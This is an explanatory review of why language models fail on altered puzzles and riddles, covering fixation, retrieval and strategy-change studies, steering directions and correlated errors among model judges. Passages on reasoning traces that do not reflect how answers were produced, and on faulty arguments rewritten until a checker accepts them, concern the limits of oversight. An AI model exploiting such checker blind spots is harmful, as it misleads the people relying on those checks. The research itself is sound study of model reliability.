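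A filter picked out traces with words such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o then judged whether the model had really changed its strategy in them. On mathematics, GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with those of human readers. Only 6.3% of all traces contained a change of strategy, and these changes did not become more helpful later in training.

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, traces with a change reached the right answer 2.6% of the time, against 16.4% for the rest. This difference is exaggerated because about 83% of the traces with a change came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without one. In mathematics, traces with a change were right 14% of the time, against 33% for the rest. In crosswords, traces with a change did better, at 20% against 10%, but when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same clue, the difference could have been due to chance.

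Models may also change approach more often on hard problems. Comparing attempts at the same mathematics problem shrinks the gap from 18 points to about 8. Changing approach may not cause the remaining gap, because a model may do so when an attempt is already going badly. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also did worse in mathematics when they changed approach. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to use because the paper gives two conflicting rates of change, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.

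When people get an answer with an "aha", it is more often right than when they work it out step by step, although people have false insights too. The comparison with language models is loose, since people report a feeling and GPT-4o classified text.

Prompting a change from outside worked better. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem a second time with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by less than half a percentage point. The second pass caused the improvement, but the wording of the added sentence may not have contributed. A second pass with a neutral sentence would show how much of the gain comes from simply trying again.

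*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports more favourable results on recovery. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher. The two studies can both be right, because d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's filter would miss slips that a model corrects without announcing a new approach.

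### Whether longer reasoning helps

If the later parts of a trace do harm, cutting them off should help. Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 32B after a set number of tokens and made it answer from what it had written so far. They did this on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on the originals:

| Limit on reasoning | Altered problems correct | Original problems correct |
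|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No limit | 30% | 73% |

The original problems needed extra reasoning, but that reasoning made the model worse at the altered ones. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the decline, since a longer trace is more likely to reach the correct answer and be marked wrong. The pattern also isn't general. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its score on another set of altered problems rose from 27% to 39%.

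In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The simplest begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five distracting statements, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. When the distractors were statements about probability, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning and right 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. When they were pieces of computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. As its reasoning budget grew, OpenAI's o3 stayed about as accurate with the probability statements and became more accurate with the code.

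Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either set a reasoning budget, or set none, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The second method can't show that length causes errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning is already going wrong. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning under both methods, so in its case the longer reasoning probably did cause errors.

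*Lost in the Noise* reports that longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark when the prompt contained distractors written to resemble the problem. That result comes from ranking answers by length, so it has the same weakness.

The fruit questions may measure distraction more than fixation. Another of Gema and colleagues' tests, which borrows the wording of famous paradoxes, comes closer to measuring fixation. One example is the birthday paradox, which says that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. The altered question gives a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday in a room of n people and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often began with a remark that the problem resembled the birthday paradox, and then applied the complicated mathematics that the real paradox needs.

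Adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy when the researchers set the budget, most of all for o3. Irrelevant material normally lowers accuracy. Here it presumably hid the questions' resemblance to the paradox, which would make this a rare case of distraction weakening a lure. The added text caused the change in answers, but this explanation of how is an inference.

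When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, longer reasoning also led it to give less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it some students with their actual grades largely fixed this. Models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic problems, and on Freda Shi and colleagues' problems with one irrelevant sentence, however long they reasoned.

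Newer results are mixed. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. However, these models differ in much more than reasoning. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6 points but didn't reduce the loss from the passage. The study didn't test a neutral passage of the same length, so the 12-point drop may include plain distraction.

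Watanabe's visual illusions provide the clearest evidence that reasoning helps, because he tested the same model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on and off. It made far fewer mistakes about the physical facts with reasoning on. Leading models with reasoning on also solved nearly all of Ran and colleagues' additional physics problems. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles and report that prompts for more structured thinking reliably helped, although models still did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals.

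In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave the tempting wrong answers to questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test while playing human characters. Turning reasoning off removed most of these errors, so reasoning seems to have caused them. But people often get such questions wrong, and the models may have used reasoning to imitate human mistakes. In that case, the errors would not be evidence of fixation.

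Longer reasoning seems to help when a problem needs calculation or provides a way to check the answer, as the leftover words do in Connections. It can hurt when the obvious answer is right but the problem resembles a harder one, because the model has more opportunity to replace that answer with a wrong one. Most of the evidence of harm comes from 2025 models. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) attributes errors that appear only with reasoning on to several causes, including over-analysis, indecision, invented facts and mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. A single fix is unlikely to remove them all.

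### Recall and reasoning inside a model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Researchers treat such a list, called a hidden state, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that separates recall from reasoning. They collected questions that mainly need reasoning, such as sums, and questions that mainly need memory, such as the name of a capital city. They then took the difference between the averages:

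direction = average state on reasoning questions − average state on memory questions

In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, a direction in the models' internal states separated reasoning questions from memory questions. The separation held across subjects and in English and Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. These results show that the states contain information about the type of question, but they don't show that the model uses it.

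To test that, Hong and colleagues changed the states while the models were answering:

new state = old state + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative α towards memory. Pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's score on reasoning-heavy exam questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, which is causal evidence, though Mistral 7B gained less than a point. In one example, Llama 3 8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, and it reasoned its way to a quarter of the speed. After a push towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change.

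The result most relevant to fixation is that pushing the models away from reasoning hurt their performance less on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, than on versions of those problems with new numbers and names. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models partly remembered the published problems. But none of the questions contained a lure, and the researchers chose which way to push according to the type of question. Someone would have to test the method on altered riddles, where the right direction is less obvious, to learn whether it can stop a model from repeating a remembered answer.

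Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gives two reasons for caution. Using a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, he separated 400 reasoning and factual questions almost perfectly with a single direction. But a simple program that only counted words separated them with 96% accuracy, so the direction may partly reflect vocabulary. He then compared the model with a version trained further in mathematical reasoning. A direction still separated the questions in that version, but its average similarity to the original direction was only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Nabi's results are correlational and don't contradict the effects of Hong and colleagues' interventions, but a direction found in one model may not work after further training.

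### Sentence patterns and topics

A lure from memory can be smaller than a whole puzzle. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) found that models can link a topic to a pattern of grammar. Asked "Where is Paris located?", a model correctly answers "France". It may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

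To study this in a controlled setting, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, answered 94% of questions correctly when the pattern matched the topic and 40% when the pattern belonged to another topic. With the matching pattern, it still gave the trained answer 93% of the time after the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. That figure fell to 13% when they used random words instead, so the nonsense question about Paris isn't typical of these models.

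The researchers created the link between pattern and answer through training, and changing the pattern changed the answer, so this result is causal. But they tested only the models' inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't identify the internal mechanism. The effect also varied among models they hadn't trained this way. When they swapped the patterns, OLMo 2 7B fell from 85% to 48% at judging the mood of tweets, while Llama 4 Maverick barely changed at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

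Altered riddles usually keep the grammar of the original, so the sentence pattern could help trigger the old answer even in a model that can't recite the riddle. This would fit Malek and colleagues' finding that models did better on trivialised puzzles after rewording.

### Why a trace may not show what produced the answer

A reasoning trace doesn't include the hidden-state calculations that produce each of its tokens. The model could reach an answer early and then generate steps that lead to it. Something in the prompt could also sway the answer without appearing in the trace.

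Models' written reasoning did not always support their answers. The model o1 reached the correct answer to the chameleon puzzle through an invalid argument, and DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected a physics formula in its reasoning but often still gave the value that formula produces.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, studied puzzles with several correct solutions. Models kept returning the same solution, usually the one a search would find first if it started with the items that had the fewest options. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the options shifted the answers as expected from such a search, by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three main models. The written reasoning also looked like such a search, but Hou and Tang don't conclude that the models perform one, because a different internal process could produce the same text and answers.

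They also found that models could easily find some solutions they rarely gave. In the puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave the least common solution only 4–10% of the time, but 95–100% of the time when extra clues ruled out the other five. The test is imperfect because the clues also made the puzzles easier, but it suggests that a model can omit an answer from hundreds of traces and still be able to find it.

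Outside researchers can't read the full traces of some models, including o3-mini, whose traces Gema and colleagues could not analyse. This may also affect Jang and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's models. They counted o4-mini as noticing the changed condition in only 40% of the puzzles. In the rest, it may have overlooked the condition, or it may have noticed it in reasoning that the visible text left out.

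Traces are still useful. Stopping Qwen3 32B early changed its answers, so the text it would otherwise have written must have affected them. Researchers could test the effect of a single sentence in a similar way, by editing it. In the rabbit puzzle, they could change "temporarily infertile" back to "permanently infertile" in the trace and let the model continue from there. If it then answered that the number of rabbits never changes, the reinterpretation probably caused the error. If it still arrived at the Fibonacci numbers some other way, the cause would more likely lie elsewhere.

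## Three explanations of the errors

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle has at least three possible explanations, and the evidence from traces and model internals doesn't settle which is right. The model may fixate as people do, with a strong learned solution overriding a weaker correct one. It may retrieve a memorised answer without working on the problem as stated. Or it may reasonably guess that an odd question contains a mistake, or that a question worded like a riddle has a trick.

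### A stronger solution wins

The case for fixation starts from the way the opening of a model's answer pulls the rest towards whatever usually follows such an opening. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compare this to how one idea reminds a person of related ones. They asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas, one at a time, with the earlier ideas still in view. They report that early ideas constrained later ones in the model "just as" in people, and that the results held for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol.

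Under this explanation, a model given an altered puzzle has two solutions available. The old one starts out stronger because it appeared so often in training, and each sentence the model writes in line with it makes it stronger. This fits the case of the model that read that the rabbits were permanently infertile but still went back to the Fibonacci numbers. Malek and colleagues describe a similar case with an easy version of a river-crossing puzzle, where the model seemed to know that the problem was different but gave made-up reasons for repeating the original solution.

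The product experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism itself than for the claim that it explains errors on misleading problems. The task contains no lure, and although ten similar ideas for fitness gadgets make a dull list, none of them is a wrong answer.

### A memorised answer

If the model is retrieving, the wording of the question triggers a familiar answer, and the model writes it out without any other solution competing with it.

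One of Malek and colleagues' examples shows this. In a famous problem, Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is a bank teller, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the altered version, Linda's description includes that she is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 named the famous problem, explained correctly that adding a detail can never make a description more probable, and chose the bank teller, which answers the original question but not the altered one.

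In another case, o1 copied the solution to a different puzzle that also involved socks. The two puzzles differ by more than a typo, so o1 guessing that the writer meant the other puzzle can't explain this error.

However, retrieval can't explain why the agents in Ye's experiment went back to tools that had stopped working, because they had picked up that habit during the session.

### Common tasks and common answers

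A model can also rely on its training text without having memorised the particular question. Because developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of internet text, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would be more accurate when the task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less. These effects should appear even in tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on frequency.

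Decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is one such task. People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is more than 100 times rarer. GPT-4, which had no reasoning mode, correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

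GPT-4's accuracy depended on the answer as well as the task. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer with Bayes' rule. Predicting the most likely output for an input is the same as finding the output that maximises

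P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the question fits the answer, and the second is how common the answer is in general. The second factor makes no difference to a solver that understands the cipher perfectly, because only one sentence fits, but if the solver's understanding is imperfect, several sentences seem to fit and the common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave somewhat as if it calculated the two factors, not that it literally does so.

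An altered riddle is hard for such a system because the old answer is common and fits the new question almost perfectly. The model could therefore get it wrong without reciting anything or being stuck on the old answer in any interesting sense.

On this explanation, rare tasks are harder for models but not necessarily impossible. The same team tested an early version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. But it did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens on the second letters. Training a model to reason evidently weakened the influence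 of frequency without removing it.

### A reasonable guess

Readers often correct other people's sentences. Most people take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) treats this as a sensible inference, because mothers often give things to daughters and writers often drop a short word like "to". Similar reasoning helps explain why people accept some sentences that make no sense, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) found that the probability of the plausible intended meanings helped predict the strength of the illusion.

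Language models do something similar. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), the December 2022 version of ChatGPT gave non-literal readings to 92% of sentences like the one about the candle. It did so less often for "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where a non-literal reading assumes that the writer added a word by mistake. People show the same pattern. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini favoured the plausible reading more when they had to do a second task at the same time.

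Riddles give another reason to guess, because people seldom ask "How is that possible?" about something that obviously is. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday either made a mistake or has a trick in mind, unless they are testing the listener.

Fascendini and colleagues anticipate this defence and accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational if questions worded like riddles nearly always have one. But they argue that this changes only the name of the behaviour, because the models still don't use the content to determine whether a trick is needed.

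This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the errors are harmless, but it overstates the result. The models looked for a trick on 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, so the content did influence them. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for one on an estimated 3% of the altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. The reply also doesn't identify the cause, which matters for fixing the problem. If a model is guessing at the writer's intentions, for example, it should stop guessing when the writer states them.

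The marking provides better evidence against the defence. Fascendini and colleagues accepted some trick answers to altered riddles if they made sense of the text. For example, they accepted the answer that the cowboy's horse was named after a day if it also had the cowboy leaving on the Monday. A model sensibly following the conventions of riddles would have looked for a trick that fit the text, but many of the wrong answers didn't fit.

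Models also have no general tendency to look beyond the literal meaning of a text. *PILAPS* (2026), which tested whether models understand implied meanings in two languages, found that overly literal interpretation was the most common error for nearly every model. It accounted for more than 84% of errors on irony and indirect speech. A general habit of looking for implied meanings therefore can't explain the errors, though a model might still have learned to expect tricks in riddles specifically.

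### How much "exactly as written" should matter

A small calculation shows what a reasonable guesser would do. Take the trivialised chameleon puzzle, in which the 13 purple chameleons became 15. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose a million people send a model a text that looks like this puzzle. Of these, 990,000 mean the famous version, and one in 1,000 of them types 15 for 13 by accident, which makes 990 slips. The other 10,000 want a changed version, and one in 20 of them makes exactly this change, which makes 500. When the model sees the 15,

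probability of a slip = 990 ÷ (990 + 500) = 66%

Now suppose the message also says "Read this exactly as written." Perhaps 20% of the people who changed the puzzle on purpose would add that, or 100 of them. People who made a slip believe that their text is right, so a few of them might add it too, say 1%, or about 10:

probability of a slip = 10 ÷ (10 + 100) = 9%

The instruction should therefore make a slip less likely than a deliberate change. A slip would remain the more likely explanation only if it had been more than 20 times as likely as a deliberate change before the instruction, and here it was twice as likely.

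The number of changes also affects whether a typo is a plausible explanation. One riddle that all nine models could recite describes an echo as something that speaks without a mouth, hears without ears and has no body. The altered version has a mouth, ears and a body, and the answer is a person. Someone is unlikely to make all three changes by accident, so assuming a typo would not be a reasonable basis for answering "an echo".

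Even when the user probably meant the famous version of a problem, answering that version without saying so is rarely the best reply. The model can answer the question as written and mention the famous version. Fascendini and colleagues discouraged this by asking for one definitive answer in their prompt, but chatbot users don't normally ask for that.

Yan and colleagues gave models roughly this instruction, telling them that the problems were correct, and it helped only a little. If most of the errors had come from models guessing that a problem contained a slip, the instruction should have helped much more. The wording may have weakened the effect, though, because a model given an unsolvable problem could have taken this assurance to mean that a solution existed.

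### Telling the explanations apart

Four changes to an experiment could help to separate the explanations:

| Change | If the model fixates | If it retrieves | If it guesses sensibly | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the setting | Fewer errors, but some remain because the old method still seems to fit | Errors mostly disappear | Errors mostly disappear, as there is no famous text to mistype | Yes, by Malek and colleagues |
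| State that the text is exact | Some improvement | Little improvement | Large improvement | Yes, by Yan and colleagues and Jang and colleagues |
| Use a more famous puzzle | More errors | More errors | More errors, unless the text is declared exact | Yes, by Fascendini and colleagues, but without declaring the text exact |
| Ask for a restatement first | Correct restatement, then the old answer | The restatement slides back to the famous version | The restatement points out the oddity | Only indirectly |

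Rewording can help rule out plain inability, but it does little to separate these three explanations, because it should help under all of them. The size of the benefit is more informative. Rewording recovered most of what GPT-4o had lost on the trivialised puzzles but only a third of what o1 had lost. The large recovery is what we would expect from retrieval, while the small one makes fixation on a method or some other weakness more plausible.

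Varying only a puzzle's fame has the same drawback. A more informative experiment would vary both fame and whether the prompt says the text is exact. If models are treating the altered wording as a mistake, that instruction should remove most of the extra errors on famous puzzles. If they are retrieving a memorized answer, famous puzzles should still cause more errors than obscure ones. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

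Jang and colleagues propose restating the problem as a remedy, but it would also make a good test. The closest evidence comes from the medical cases, where GPT-5 never mentioned the changed evidence in about a third of its failures but did in the rest. This split suggests that no single explanation covers all the errors, even for one model on one task.

Sensible guessing probably accounts for a minority of the errors, because telling models that the text is exact removes so few of them. Retrieval best explains answers that nearly copy published solutions, and fixation best explains cases where reasoning models state the new condition correctly and then override it. The evidence comes mostly from models released in 2025 or earlier.

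### Gaps that are closing

Errors on altered puzzles may not need a special explanation. They could be a temporary weakness, like miscounting the letters in words such as "strawberry", which models used to be notorious for. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way.

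The leading models' results on the physics problems and o3's results on the trivialised puzzles both support this view. Yan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.72 between models' scores on original and altered problems, so models that scored higher on the originals generally scored higher on the altered versions too.

The riddles don't show the same pattern. Across the nine models Fascendini and colleagues tested with reasoning off, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1, and without Gemini 3.1 Pro it is about −0.6. Models that were better at riddles were not generally better at noticing that a riddle had lost its trick. In October 2026, the two Claude models Watanabe tested still reported illusions in five kinds of control picture that contained none, even with reasoning on.

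The errors are probably becoming rarer, but that doesn't explain what causes them. As with the Connections puzzles, it is unclear whether newer models are less prone to giving the old answer or just have time to correct it.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Malek and colleagues conclude from their results that models imitate their training data "rather than performing true reasoning", but this is no longer tenable as a general claim about models.

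OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question open for roughly 90 years. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists three more results from November. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance, proved that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down without any outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for fluids with friction. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to generate a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. All four proofs exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

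These models surely retrieved known methods, but they couldn't have retrieved proofs that nobody had written. Tao notes that the November Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes that mathematicians had expected to work, and people contributed to at least the two fluid proofs in his list. Still, mathematicians rely on known methods too, and combining them into a proof of an open problem is reasoning by any ordinary standard.

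So models don't only retrieve, but they may still do so when a question looks familiar. Searching for a proof and answering an altered riddle also take place under very different conditions. A system searching for a proof can make many attempts, and the checker rejects every one that contains a false step, so a tempting wrong idea only wastes time. The models that answered the altered riddles had no such chance to catch a mistake. A proof checker also wouldn't catch the error that o1 made about Linda, because o1's argument was a valid answer to the famous question.

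### Similar scores, different causes

In Fascendini and colleagues' study, people made most of their errors on the original riddles, while models made most of theirs on the altered versions. This suggests that they find riddles hard for different reasons, even though their average scores across both kinds were similar, at 65.8% for people and 67.9% for models.

People and models can make the same error at the same rate for different reasons. A person might choose the lion's door because they stopped reading at "hasn't eaten in three", but a model takes in the whole question before it answers, so its error must have another cause. McCoy and colleagues add that tests designed for people tend to reveal what models and people have in common and to miss weaknesses that only models have. A person who can decode a shift of 13 can generally decode a shift of 12, so nobody designing a test for people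 would think to try both.

Comparing results question by question is more informative than comparing averages. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 42 open-weight models this way on everyday reasoning. People's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher on questions where a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger. This held after controlling for the type of question and how common its wording was. The result is modest evidence that people and models find the same questions hard, though possibly for different reasons.

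The measure can also create a difference between models and people. Deng and colleagues point out that a common automatic measure gave two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit a similarity of 0.37, but gave a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope 0.71, largely because the model described both in the same terms. They also object that researchers often give models helpful instructions that the people in the comparison never receive.

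Giving models and people the same remedy is a better test of whether their fixation has the same cause. Deng and colleagues reduced fixation in models by having them draft short titles and make them more different before writing out the full ideas. They expected this to help people less, because people who try not to think of an example tend to keep thinking of it. If a remedy works on models but not on people, their fixation probably has different causes.

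## What this means for people and models that check work

People and models that fail on misleading problems may also miss errors when they check work, whatever the cause of their failures. This is partly inference, because most of the experiments tested how they answered questions, and few tested whether they could find an error that a lure helped to hide.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Take an invented checker that is right on 98% of ordinary items and 60% of traps, where a trap is a faulty item that a lure makes look sound. Its overall accuracy depends on t, the share of items that are traps:

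accuracy = (1 − t) × 98% + t × 60%

If one item in a hundred is a trap, the checker is right 97.6% of the time, so a test on typical items would barely reveal the weakness. If half the items are traps, it is right 79% of the time. Someone who chose every item could lower its accuracy to 60% by using only traps.

This can happen without bad intentions. Suppose someone keeps rewriting a faulty argument until the checker accepts it, and each version has a 40% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of five versions gets through is

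1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

The true figure could be lower, since a checker that catches one version will probably catch similar ones. But the checker is bad at judging any faulty argument that survives this process. Developers who reward a model for answers a checker approves could end up selecting errors in the same way.

### Adding a second checker

Suppose a second checker also misses 40% of traps, and an objection from either one stops the item. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of traps. If they miss exactly the same traps, 40% still get through.

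Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two invented checkers, this comes to 0.16 + 0.24ρ.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated errors are between models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, the two invented checkers, which each miss 40% of traps, would both miss the same 29%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. The judges' items weren't chosen as traps, and traps that lead every model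 to the same mistake would presumably raise the correlation further.

More judges help less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was only 0.206, but the ten votes carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

Using models from different developers may do little to prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. But Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple programs that read each model's internal state, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 while the share of false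 claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from the same company. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models were much less alike, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were wrong more often. A majority vote of eleven mixed judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

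Models may also agree on the same wrong answer, as one would expect if a lure were responsible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A misconception shared by many models can easily win a majority vote. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because using the best model requires knowing in advance which one it is.

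### When a model sees a wrong answer

Those models judged separately. A model that reads someone else's reasoning before it judges may also pick up the mistake from the text.

*RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams, such as working out who sits next to whom. The reasoning model QwQ 32B was given flawed solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and asked whether the reasoning was sound. It found fault with 44.1% of them, accepted 45.2%, and reached its 8,192-token limit on the rest. In one case, it praised the logical steps of a solution based on a misread clue about who sat where.

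Halder and colleagues then had QwQ recheck solutions it had wrongly accepted. It reversed its verdict in only 4.4% of cases, a pattern they call "error fixation". But it ran out of tokens in 51.3% of cases, so the fairer figure is 12 reversals among the 133 cases it finished, or 9%, which is still very low.

QwQ's failure to catch errors could be largely due to its inability to solve the puzzles. It solved only 51% of the puzzles itself, and a judge that can't solve a puzzle will struggle to find a subtle mistake in a solution. This could also help explain why QwQ caught only 17.3% of its own errors. Those all come from puzzles it had just failed, whereas DeepSeek-R1's errors include some on puzzles QwQ could solve. A better test would give QwQ the same puzzles with and without the flawed solution and count how often it made the same mistake in each case.

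An answer given without reasoning can also sway a model if enough others seem to support it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked a different word.

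With ten invented participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if it was one they sometimes used themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never used but that meant nearly the same as their favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Five participants had almost as much influence as ten.

These results don't show that the models would accept a plainly wrong answer, and the zero is some evidence that they might not. When two words both fit a sentence, it is reasonable to go along with ten other people. But the pattern resembles Sheridan and Reingold's chess results, in which a familiar move misled players when it was good enough but rarely did when it was a blunder. A plausible error in someone else's work would probably mislead a checker more often than an absurd one.

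### Misleading sources

Checkers often look things up, and their sources may be wrong too. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tests models on questions for which a web search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. On the hardest 111 questions, GPT-5 with search and high reasoning effort got 43.2% right, and o3 got 14.4%. The scores were low partly because the team kept only questions that several earlier models had failed on every attempt.

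The best evidence that search results can do harm comes from testing a model on the same questions with and without them. On a larger set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when the prompt included search results. On the questions whose answers never change, it fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. Evidently, the search results caused the model to get some of these questions wrong that it could answer correctly without them.

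Models struggled even without misleading pages. When Pham and colleagues gave models only a page that supported the right answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. Models also did slightly better on questions where the search results conflicted than on those where no result had the answer, so missing information seems to have hurt accuracy at least as much as wrong information.

More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high effort, and o4-mini's score fell from 6.3% to 4.5%. The o4-mini drop amounts to two questions, so it is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers scores.

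People also found the questions hard. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, compared with 28.0% for o3, the best model in that comparison. The best of the five researchers scored 64.0%.

### When a person sees a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Researchers have studied it for decades in fields such as aviation and medicine. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly advised against a drug.

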